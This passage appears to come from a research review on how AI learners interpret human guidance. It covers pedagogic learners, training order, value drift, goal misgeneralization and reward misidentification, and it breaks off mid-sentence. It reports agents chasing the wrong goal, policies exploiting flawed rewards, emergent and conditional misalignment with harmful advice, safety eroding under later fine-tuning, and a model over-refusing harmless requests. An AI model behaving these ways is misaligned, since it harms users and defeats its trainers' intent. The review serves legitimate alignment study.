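Milli and Dragan tested the two learners on demonstrations from 60 people in the experiments of *Showing versus Doing*. The participants moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colors, and each color was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others knew that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would also earn money for that person's points. These teachers visited several safe colors and looped over safe tiles more often than the first group did.

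Each learner had to guess which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic learner with literal people did significantly worse than the literal learner with people who were teaching. But even when people were trying to teach, the pedagogic learner did slightly worse than the literal one. The difference wasn't significant, so the safest reading is that assuming that people were teaching didn't help. The pedagogic learner did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem was that real people differed from the model.

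One difference is that people vary in how pedagogic they are. The literal model was the better description of 90% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of those who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, since even at 90% the pedagogic learner would have been ahead. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal learner is more robust to them.

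An obvious remedy is to give the learner a better model of people. A mixture of literal and pedagogic behavior predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but a learner that used the mixture inferred their goals no better. Milli and Dragan proved that better prediction can even make inference worse, using nine imaginary demonstrations:

| True goal | Demonstration 1 | Demonstration 2 | Demonstration 3 |
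|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

One model of the teacher has the right demonstration frequencies for both goals, while another has them right for A but swaps those of demonstrations 2 and 3 for B. The data are four times as probable under the accurate model. But if the learner considers A and B equally likely at the start, the inaccurate model assigns a higher probability to the nine true goals, 0.148 against 0.125. This is because the accurate model leaves the learner undecided after demonstration 2, while the inaccurate one favors B by two to one, and B was the goal in two of the three cases with that demonstration.

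The inaccurate model performs better here because its error cancels out an error in the learner's starting assumption. B is twice as common as A in the data, but the learner assumes that they are equally common. With the right starting assumption, the accurate model would also favor B by two to one. It is therefore hard to judge a learner's model of the teacher separately from the learner's other assumptions.

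### The case for assuming a teacher

Earlier work had given good reasons to build pedagogic learners. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) described a game in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. They proved that a person who acts as if alone does not play optimally, and that the best joint strategies include active teaching.

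Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, applied this to a simulated kitchen. In one scenario, the robot expects salad, but the person wants soup and so waits instead of adding spinach. A pedagogic robot infers soup, because someone who wanted salad would have preferred to add the spinach. A literal robot seeing the same actions fails to infer the right recipe. With four recipes and fairly reliable simulated people, the pedagogic pair made the right dish 97% of the time and the literal pair 46%. When the simulated people were very erratic, the rates fell to 29% and 24%.

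These results don't contradict Milli and Dragan, because the simulated cooks behaved exactly as the robot assumed, and Milli and Dragan's proof also ranks that matched pedagogic pair highest. Evidence from real teachers is harder to reconcile with their work. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked 40 people to teach a friend text patterns, such as "exactly five digits", by giving examples. People often made a negative example by slightly editing a positive one, such as turning 12345 into 1234. A learner that expected helpful examples generally did better than one that didn't (0.8 to 0.25 in one setting) and never did clearly worse.

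That learner's task was easier than the one in the grid experiment. It chose among only three candidate patterns at a time, and its model of teaching drew on examples people had given for those patterns. Participants in the grid experiment also had to reach the goal, while these participants only had to teach. Even so, 6.6% of their labels were wrong, and Ouyang and Frank warn that such errors could do more harm to a learner that treats every example as helpful.

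Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply to the worry about robustness with a different argument. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. For one target shape, the only good next move is to put a block at the side. For the other, the side and the top are equally good. If the robot's initial belief in the first shape is b, a literal robot that sees the person choose the side raises it to at most

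$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With b at 50%, the result is 67%, the same as in the grass example. With b at 25%, it is only 40%, so the robot still builds the second shape. Placing a block on top wouldn't help, since that move fits only the second shape. Whenever b is below a third, the person has no move that prevents the mistake.

A pedagogic robot treats the side block as evidence against the second shape, because someone who wanted that shape could have used the top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this gives people more control even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. That seems right for someone who is trying to correct the robot. But because the robot is more responsive, a literal person who wants the second shape and happens to choose the side will also move its belief a long way in the wrong direction.

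### Learners that report what they have understood

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate assumptions about people. One obstacle to teaching is that the teacher often doesn't know what the learner already does. Booth, Sharma and colleagues review 35 works in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* and point out that many interfaces ask people to judge a single run of a robot's behavior, although people need to see the behavior vary to understand it. COACH has the same problem, because people can compare an action with the learner's usual behavior only if they know what that behavior is.

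A learner can help by reporting what it has understood. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) considers a household robot with several teachers. One family member teaches it where the cutlery goes, another teaches it where the mug goes, and then the first needlessly teaches it where the mug goes again. To prevent this, the robot shows the teacher two table arrangements and marks the one it has learned to prefer. It can choose a pair that summarizes its own beliefs, or one that corrects what it thinks is the teacher's biggest misconception about the robot.

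In simulations with four alternating teachers, the number of rounds needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy grew in proportion to the number of features. For 20 features, the reported rates work out as follows:

| Who chooses the comparisons | Rounds |
|---|---|
| The learner | 32 |
| Teachers who always know what the learner knows | 16 |
| Teachers who see only their own lessons | 22 |
| The same teachers, with corrective statements | 19 |

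Summaries of the learner's beliefs helped with 10 features but not with 20 or more. The corrective statements also helped in a study where 101 people took turns with a simulated co-teacher to teach a robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. The robot's final preferences were closer to the target with corrective statements than with summaries or no statements, but the effects were small, at most 0.3 standard deviations. People's own turns improved the robot's preferences more with corrective statements than with no statements, but not more than with summaries. The robot's choice of statements also relies on an assumption about the teacher, that people revise their picture of the robot just as the robot would.

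### When both teacher and student are language models

A language model that receives written feedback has to work out which part of its answer the criticism concerns and what to change. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) measured how much improvement depends on the student and how much on the teacher. They paired thirteen open-weight models in every combination on four kinds of task, including olympiad mathematics and programming. After each wrong answer, the teacher model wrote feedback and the student tried again, up to ten attempts in all. The student's weights did not change, so the study measures how models use feedback within a conversation, not what they would learn from training on it.

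The choice of student explained 77% to 97% of the variation in improvement, depending on the task, while the choice of teacher explained 1% to 12%. Part of the student's share doesn't reflect how it interprets feedback, because models also improve by trying again. In mathematics, students gained 21 percentage points from repeated attempts without feedback, 25 with feedback they wrote themselves, and 37 with the best teacher for each student. The models ranged from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, and teachers would probably have explained more of the variation among a narrower range of students.

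The choice of teacher could still make a substantial difference for a given student, but in 29% to 41% of comparable pairs of teachers, the one that solved fewer problems itself got better results from the student. Letting teachers see the answer helped most on a set of language puzzles, where it raised the final accuracy of students from Google's Gemma family from 20% to 46%. Some of that gain may have come from teachers giving the answer away, a risk that Cupiał and colleagues note.

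## Does the order of guidance change what is learned?

Some learners reach the same result whatever the order of the hints. A version-space learner eliminates the same rules whichever hint comes first, so the five emails that teach the spam rule can be shown in any order. If the person stops after three, the rules left depend on which three were shown, but after all five only the right one remains.

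The same is true of a learner that weighs rules by probability, provided that the hints are independent. This means that for any given rule, getting one hint doesn't change the chances of getting another. The learner multiplies its initial belief in a rule h by the probability of each hint, and the order of the factors doesn't affect a product:

$$P(h \mid d_1, d_2) \propto P(h)\, P(d_1 \mid h)\, P(d_2 \mid h)$$

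Independence fails if, for example, praise depends on the learner's progress.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights a little after each small batch of examples. Zhu and colleagues call such learners sequential, because the teacher has to choose both the examples and their order. For example, a learner might hold one number that starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each label. If the labels are 1 and then 0, the number goes to 0.5 and ends at 0.25. If they are 0 and then 1, it stays at 0 and ends at 0.5.

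In general, if the learner starts at 0 and moves a fraction a of the way toward each of n labels y, it ends at

$$w_n = a \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-a)^{\,n-i}\, y_i$$

With *a* = 1/2 and ten labels, the last label has a weight of 1/2 and the first a weight of 1/1,024. Repeating the pair doesn't remove the effect. Over many rounds of "1, 0", the learner's estimate after each round approaches one-third, while over many rounds of "0, 1" it approaches two-thirds. The effect disappears if the learner moves all the way to the first label, halfway to the second, a third of the way to the third, and so on, because its estimate is then always the plain average of the labels so far.

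Real networks take small steps, so swapping two neighboring examples changes little. With a step size of 0.01, swapping a 1 and a 0 changes the result by only 0.0001. Order matters much more when the examples come in long blocks. A hundred 1s followed by a hundred 0s end at 0.23, while the reverse order ends at 0.63. Language models get their guidance in long blocks, such as fine-tuning followed by preference optimization.

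*Commutator Memory* (2026) tests for this effect in language models by training on two data sources in both orders, with the same content and total exposure. The trained weights contained a component due to the order, and swapping the sources reversed its sign. The one-number learner shows the same pattern, since its two results, 0.25 and 0.5, are 0.125 below and above their average of 0.375.

### Choosing each example after seeing the learner's state

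A teacher can plan the whole sequence of examples in advance or choose each one after seeing which rule the learner currently holds. In *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) worked out when observing the learner reduces the number of examples needed.

For most of the learners described so far, the teacher gains nothing from watching the learner during training. If a version-space learner may pick any rule that still fits, the teacher has to eliminate every rival to the target rule, whichever one the learner currently holds. If the learner has a fixed order of preference, the teacher can work out in advance which rivals to eliminate. Watching also doesn't help with a gradient learner whose starting point and update rule the teacher knows. If the learner starts at 0 and moves halfway to each example, the teacher can calculate every later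 value. So the order of examples can matter a great deal even when the teacher gains nothing from watching.

Watching can help only if the learner's next rule depends on its current one and the learner sometimes has a tie between possible next rules. Chen and colleagues describe such a learner with a function σ, which is smaller for rules that are more attractive from where the learner now stands. Of the rules H that still fit, it moves to one with the smallest value:

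$$h_{t+1} \in \arg\min_{h' \in H_{t+1}} \sigma(h'; h_t)$$

Two such learners can have the same version space and still hold different rules, because they got there by different routes.

In their main example, the concept is one or two rectangles on a grid, and the teacher reveals whether single cells lie inside. The learner prefers to keep the number of rectangles it has and to move as few edges as possible. If it starts with two rectangles and the target is only one, a "no" in the middle of the unwanted rectangle makes the learner shrink it, but several ways of shrinking it may be equally easy. A teacher who sees which part is left can put the next "no" in the middle of that part, while a teacher who can't see has to rule out all the cells that might be left. If the initial rule covers |h₀| cells, a lesson planned without seeing the learner's choices is longer than one that adapts to them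 by a factor of at least the order of |h₀|/log|h₀|, which is roughly ten for 64 cells, ignoring constants.

People seem to learn in a similar way. When 215 people drew rectangles to fit a set of revealed cells, then adjusted the rectangles when the set of cells changed, they preferred small changes. If the first set required two rectangles but one was enough for the second, they kept two in 89% of trials. The interface let them drag existing edges, which may have encouraged small changes.

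In a second experiment, 200 people learned from an adaptive teacher, from one that greedily eliminated the most rules, or from random examples. The adaptive teacher needed significantly fewer examples, and most of this advantage came from lessons that went from two rectangles to one. When the target had two rectangles, the greedy teacher did almost as well as the adaptive one.

### From easy to hard

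Curriculum learning presents examples in a planned sequence, usually from simple to difficult. Some theory supports this order. Zhu and colleagues cite a result that perceptrons, simple classifiers that adjust their boundary after each mistake, have much better guarantees of fast learning when examples far from the boundary come before those close to it. The people who taught a cut-off by starting at the two ends and working inward wasted examples on a version-space learner, but their order would have suited a perceptron.

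Most recent tests of training order in language models concern pretraining, which uses ordinary text instead of human guidance. They are still informative because researchers can train models on the same text, sorted or shuffled, and compare the results.

In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained models of half a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). They sorted the text by one of six measures of difficulty, such as length or variety of vocabulary, and compared each order with a random shuffle of the same text. Five of the six orders gave better benchmark scores up to about 4 billion tokens. By the end, the advantage had mostly narrowed or disappeared. The best order, by variety of vocabulary, reached a peak score 1.8% above the shuffled model's.

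Sorting also changes *which* text a model has seen halfway through training, so an early lead could come from better text. To check this, Zhang and colleagues took the text that some of the sorted models had seen before their best scores, shuffled it and trained new models on it. The new models did better than models trained on random text but worse than those that saw the same text in sorted order, so the choice of text and its order each explain part of the gain. The effect of a good start can also last. After training on another 10 billion shuffled tokens, the model that had started with text sorted by vocabulary scored up to 3.5% higher than the one that had started with shuffled text.

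It is less clear that going from easy to hard is what helps. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) sorted documents by influence, an estimate of how much training on one document helps a model predict the others. They got the estimates from a model trained in random order, then trained new models on about 10 million words. Some influence-based orders raised average accuracy by more than ten percentage points for RoBERTa models and more than four for Llama models. However, neither low-to-high nor high-to-low influence was consistently better.

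The worst orders for the Llama models lowered accuracy by three to five points. These orders went through the documents section by section without returning to earlier sections, while most of the better orders covered all the text in every pass.

An order can also help one ability and harm another. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, using identical samples in every order. One order started with text that has little variety in its verbs, and another with text full of rare words. The researchers then tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The table shows accuracy on two of these tests, one about clauses with a "wh" word such as "what" and one about phrases such as "at least five":

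| Parameters | "Wh" clauses: random order | "Wh" clauses: sorted by verb variety | "At least" phrases: random order | "At least" phrases: sorted by word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 42.4% | 54.6% | 61.9% | 35.5% |
| 31 million | 55.5% | 74.2% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| 70 million | 63.9% | 77.5% | 75.5% | 43.8% |
| 160 million | 75.0% | 76.2% | 95.3% | 80.5% |
| 410 million | 83.7% | 82.2% | 85.6% | 89.1% |

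On average, sorting by verb variety raised scores on the first ability by about 9 points, and sorting by word frequency lowered scores on the second by about 14. Both effects disappeared or reversed in the largest model shown. Elgaar and Amiri chose these tests because their results differed between orders, so the averages probably overstate how much order matters for grammar in general. A third order, by the age at which people learn the words, had no consistent effect.

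To check whether the direction matters, the researchers reversed the verb order for the 31-million-parameter model. The model then lost its late advantage in accuracy on eight general benchmarks. But sorting by words also sorts by source. The frequency order, for example, put much of the computer code early and much of the web text late, so the study can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter.

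The order of training examples can change what looks like a network's inductive bias. In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) trained networks on 96 artificial languages that differed only in word order. Some networks saw sentences in random order, while others started with three-word sentences and worked up to eight words. For one design, the LSTM, how easy each language was with the curriculum was almost unrelated to how easy it was without it (a correlation of 0.04 on short test sentences). Repeated runs of the same training agreed much better. Someone who tested only one order might mistake these preferences for a fixed property of the design.

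The curriculum changed more than the order of the sentences, because it also repeated some earlier ones. El-Naggar and colleagues added 5% of the sentences of each earlier length to every new stage so that the networks wouldn't forget what they had learned from them.

### When later training undoes earlier guidance

Models can also forget human guidance in this way. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained two chat models on a series of ordinary tasks, in six different orders, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. None of the tasks was meant to affect compliance, but it rose after every sequence, on average from 52.1% to 68.7% for a Mistral model and from 5.8% to 33.5% for a Llama model. The size of the increase depended on the order of the tasks. Training on a series of coding tasks alone also weakened the models' safety, so the cause isn't simply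 a change of subject.

The one-number learner shows why this can happen even when no hint contradicts the earlier lesson, if the same weights serve several purposes. Later examples that don't involve harmful requests can still change the weights that produce refusals. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, as El-Naggar and colleagues did.

Keeping a model close to its earlier behavior also preserves its earlier mistakes. Before the extra training, the Llama model refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that looked suspicious, and the Mistral model complied with about half of the harmful requests. To correct either fault, the later training has to override part of the earlier training.

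### Which stage sets a model's stances

Evidence on values suggests that earlier stages of training have more influence than the last, whereas the forgetting results suggest the opposite. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances that models took on political and moral questions during supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimization. The models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion.

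Their test has 550 questions, fifty on each of eleven topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, taken from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. A typical question is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic. Two of the researchers checked a hundred answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. The test measures what a model writes when asked directly, which might differ from how it acts on the same topic in other tasks.

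They fine-tuned each model on one of two datasets:

- WildChat consists of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot. On the test's topics, 72.3% of the sampled conversations were neutral, mostly because the chatbot had declined to take a side.
- Alpaca consists of instructions and answers written by a language model. On the same topics, 67% of the sampled examples were supportive.

The models took on the stance of their dataset. On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and this probability neared its peak within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 but raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Neither dataset was meant to teach a view on immigration.

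Preference optimization then used two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three methods: PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, a relative of DPO that scores responses without reference to the starting model. Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting changes as minimal. Most were small, but on climate action SimPO raised support by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20, both more than the 0.15 that Alpaca added on immigration.

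The researchers explain the generally small shifts by the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected responses take nearly the same stance and differ in style or length, so the annotators' choices carry little information about values. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. In one version the supportive response was always the preferred one, and in the other it was always the rejected one. The table compares how much the probability of support changed with UltraFeedback and with the version that preferred support. The synthetic figures are for the smaller Llama model after WildChat:

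| Topic | Data | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | UltraFeedback | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | synthetic | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Immigration | UltraFeedback | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | synthetic | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Climate action | UltraFeedback | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate action | synthetic | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |

The explanation fits DPO very well but is less convincing for PPO and SimPO. The clearer pairs moved PPO less than the ordinary pairs did, and abortion was the only topic on which they moved SimPO much more. This may be partly because the synthetic set is about a sixth the size of UltraFeedback.

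Bhatia and colleagues also suggest that DPO amplifies stances the model already leans toward and moves it only partway toward others. On immigration, training the model to prefer opposition raised opposition by 0.46, somewhat less than training it to prefer support raised support. But on abortion, training it to prefer opposition raised opposition by 0.90, the largest shift for this model.

PPO's shifts were probably small because a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. But the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, also differed between methods. It was 0.00002 for fine-tuning and 0.00001 for DPO, but only 0.0000005 for PPO and SimPO. In the one-number example, a later block of labels has little effect if the learner takes much smaller steps by then. The paper also reports larger PPO shifts, up to 0.54, on the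 synthetic data for models fine-tuned on Alpaca. However, it gives exactly the same shifts for the Llama and Qwen models, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

The study shows that later guidance can override earlier stances if it differs clearly in values and the training method allows the model's stances to change. The study can't show that fine-tuning sets a model's values because fine-tuning comes first. Every model went through fine-tuning before preference optimization, so a stage's position always changed together with its type of data, method and learning rate.

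### Studies that swap the stages

Isolating the effect of order requires running the same two stages in both orders. *SRFT* (2025) did this with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and found that order strongly affected reasoning ability, though it did not test which concepts were learned. Reinforcement learning worked well after fine-tuning, but models trained with reinforcement learning first could learn little more from fine-tuning. Their outputs had become less varied, which the paper links to a loss of flexibility.

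Skipping the initial fine-tuning is sometimes better. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), models with no general fine-tuning gained the most from later reinforcement learning, and those with more than twenty steps of it gained substantially less.

The stages interact because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses. Fine-tuning changes those responses, so it changes the data used in the next stage, as *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out. In one of that study's experiments, reinforcement learning improved a model, but training it afterwards to imitate a teacher model made it worse.

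Such effects can stay hidden until the next stage of training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that had seen different text late in pretraining but, after fine-tuning, did equally well at following instructions, refusing requests and general tasks. The models diverged when given identical further training. Two models that seem to have learned the same concept may therefore respond differently to the same correction.

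None of these experiments swapped the stages and then measured values. Swapping them is difficult partly because reinforcement learning needs a model that can already make a reasonable attempt. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the model learns nothing if every response scores zero, which is why nearly all strong reasoning models start with imitation. DPO doesn't have this problem, because it learns from pairs of responses that already exist. Researchers could fine-tune a model on WildChat and train it with DPO on the synthetic pairs, then repeat both stages in the opposite order with the same learning rate. If the model's stances followed the fine-tuning data in both orders, the type of training would matter more than its place in the sequence.

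## What does a model learn when the guidance fits several concepts?

When hints fit several rules, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that a pretrained network can have an entirely different inductive bias from one trained from scratch. A person who gives a language model an ambiguous hint is therefore relying on tendencies that come from text the person has never seen.

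### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

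In this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. It is easy to miss from the score alone. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a program that just moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also scores its agents on the wrong goal, in levels where the two goals conflict. An agent that does badly on the right goal and well on the wrong one can't be failing mainly from lack of skill.

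A few training levels that separate the two goals make a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of levels, agents went for it far more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

But a model can keep a wrong goal despite some evidence against it. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, agents kept using location until the region was quite large. A version-space learner would have dropped "go to the corner" after the first counterexample, but a neural network can keep a rule that is usually right.

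In a third game, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, favoring color over shape like the networks in Scimeca and colleagues' experiment. This is a mistake only if the trainer meant "line" rather than "yellow", and the training levels are consistent with both.

### When the reward model learns the wrong goal

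In CoinRun, the reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong goal from it. In preference learning, the reward itself is learned from comparisons, so it can be wrong too. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, present the first systematic study of this problem. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. A program that knew the true reward compared pairs of runs, and a small neural network learned a reward model from 52,326 of these comparisons. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

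| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, reinforcement learning optimized the reward, but the reward was wrong. The reward models gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, for example 277 against 124 in feeding.

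The feeding task shows how a reward model can be so accurate and still lead to failure. Let d be the distance in centimeters from the mouth to the spoon, counted as negative when the spoon is behind the mouth. In simplified form, the true reward and the learned one are

$$r_{\text{true}} = -|d|, \qquad r_{\text{learned}} = -d$$

With the spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth, the true reward and the learned one are both −10, and at 2 cm both are −2. Nearly all the training runs kept the spoon in front of the patient's face, so the comparisons hardly distinguished the two rules. At 30 cm behind the mouth, however, the true reward is −30 and the learned one is +30. Reinforcement learning optimizes for the learned reward, so it moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's head. The test comparisons came from the same kind of runs as the training comparisons, so they couldn't reveal the problem.

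Tien and colleagues then tested what makes this worse. One factor was distractor features, which are inputs that have no effect on the true reward. In the reaching task, these were the arm's joint angles and speeds. Runs with high joint speeds happened to have slightly higher rewards, and the policy exploited this by folding the arm and spinning it very fast. Performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors, and removing them all improved it drastically. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, because there the reward model's error involved a feature that does affect the true reward.

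Noise in the comparisons also made policies much worse without lowering the reward model's test accuracy much. The researchers simulated people who choose somewhat at random, people who give more weight to the end of a run, people who skip pairs when both runs are bad, and people who make mistakes 10% of the time. With two of these kinds of noise, the reward model was at least as accurate on the test comparisons as it was without noise. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

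The third factor was partial observation. When the reward model couldn't observe the food in the feeding task, the policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97.3% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. The missing information was therefore needed to infer what the comparisons were about, but not to feed the patient.

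Tien and colleagues tried to fix the problem with one kind of penalty for straying from the situations in the training data, much as RLHF keeps a language model close to its starting point, but performance got even worse. Their networks were tiny by current standards and their preferences were synthetic, so the size of these effects may not carry over to language models. The reason test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem should still apply, since it doesn't depend on the size of the network.

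Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) asked whether better-chosen comparisons help in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In three of their six grid-world tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. In runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water coincides with success, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water. Their method picks the run whose rank would be most informative and uses comparisons to insert it into a sorted list. Three comparisons can place a run in a list of seven, and its position then supplies seven labels. On a task with lava, policies earned an average of 17.65 with this method and 8.70 with ordinary preference learning, mainly because fewer experimental runs ended with the wrong goal. With only five experimental runs per method, the statistical evidence is weak.

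### How far a language model generalizes from bad examples

According to *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), research on this problem in language models has mostly looked at response length and formatting. Those features are closely tied to annotators' tastes. A different ambiguity arises even in data without preferences, because an example of bad behavior fits both a narrow rule and a very broad one.

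Models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also start to give dangerous advice and praise Nazis. The training code fits both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", and the models partly learn the broader rule. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models can also learn a rule between the narrow one and the broad one. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model then gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions or to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were harmful.

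So the model had learned a rule closer to "sometimes be harmful when the sea comes up", which is broader than poisoning fish dishes but narrower than being harmful in general. Nobody had intended this rule or thought to test for it. Training on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat had a similar effect. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) asked for answers formatted as Python strings, the rate was 25%.

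### Contrasting pairs

The most direct way to resolve an ambiguity is to supply cases where the rules give different answers, as placing the coins randomly did. For comparisons, this means pairs of responses that differ in only one property.

Suppose a reward model scores responses by a × honesty + b × length, and that in every pair so far the preferred response was one unit more honest and one unit longer. From how consistently annotators chose it, training works out that its score should be 2 points higher:

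$$a + b = 2$$

The model could put all the weight on honesty (a = 2, b = 0), all of it on length (a = 0, b = 2), or anything in between. If the training data also includes pairs in which the responses have the same length and one is a unit more honest, length cancels out and the difference in score is just a. If annotators choose the more honest response as consistently as before, a must be 2 and b must be 0. Pairs with equal honesty and different lengths can also determine the weights. If annotators judge those pairs to be ties, b is 0.

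*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies both kinds of pair to reward models for language. A language model first lists the qualities that should matter in an answer. The method then creates pairs of answers that differ in one of those qualities, and pairs labeled as ties that differ only in other ways. This raised average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with larger gains in safety (13.18%) and reasoning (7.19%). The method doesn't need a list of spurious features, which would inevitably be incomplete. But it depends on the language model's list of relevant qualities, and if that list is wrong, the new pairs will push the reward model toward the wrong concept.

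### Naming the property that matters

Feature feedback does the same job without extra cases. In the example above, an annotator who adds "because it's more honest" tells the model that the 2 points belong to a. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) turns such a reason into a direction in the numerical space that represents a robot's behavior. Training makes the score depend on features along this direction and gives less weight to the rest. When conditions changed, the resulting reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those from other methods, and on new tasks the policies performed up to twice as well.

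A protocol called discriminative feature feedback, which Dasgupta and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes the exchange precise. The learner starts with at least one labeled example, and each round goes as follows:

1. A new case arrives, such as a picture of an animal.
2. The learner predicts a label and justifies it with an earlier case that had that label: "This is a zebra, like that one."
3. If the prediction is right, the teacher gives no further feedback.
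4. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and names a feature that the new case has and the earlier one lacks: "This is a horse, because it has no stripes."

The teacher only has to point out one relevant difference between two cases, rather than state the whole rule. This is probably much easier for someone who can recognize a concept but can't define it.

The original analysis assumed that the cases fall into a small number of groups and that a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) drop these assumptions in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*. They describe a teacher by two functions, one that labels cases and one that names a feature for each pair of cases with different labels. The learner knows a set of possible teachers and must work out which one it has. For any such set, they define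 a dimension d that equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case.

In the clearest example, each case has an infinite list of yes-or-no features, and one feature alone determines the label. A learner that gets only labels can make a mistake in every round, because infinitely many features always remain possible. With feature feedback, it makes at most one mistake. It keeps predicting "no" and points to a case in which every feature is absent. The first time it is wrong, the teacher names the feature that determines the label, and the learner is right from then on.

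This gain depends on how many features there are. With 1,024 features instead of infinitely many, a learner that got only labels could make at most ten mistakes by following the majority of the remaining candidates, since each mistake would eliminate at least half of them. The gain also depends on the teacher naming the feature that decides the label, rather than some other difference between the two cases. Bar Oz and colleagues show that if the teacher always names a feature that only the new case has, for example, the learner does no better than with labels alone.

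Relying on explanations also makes a learner more vulnerable to a teacher's errors. If the teacher breaks the protocol in up to k rounds, a learner that restarts whenever it has made more than d mistakes has a guarantee of at most

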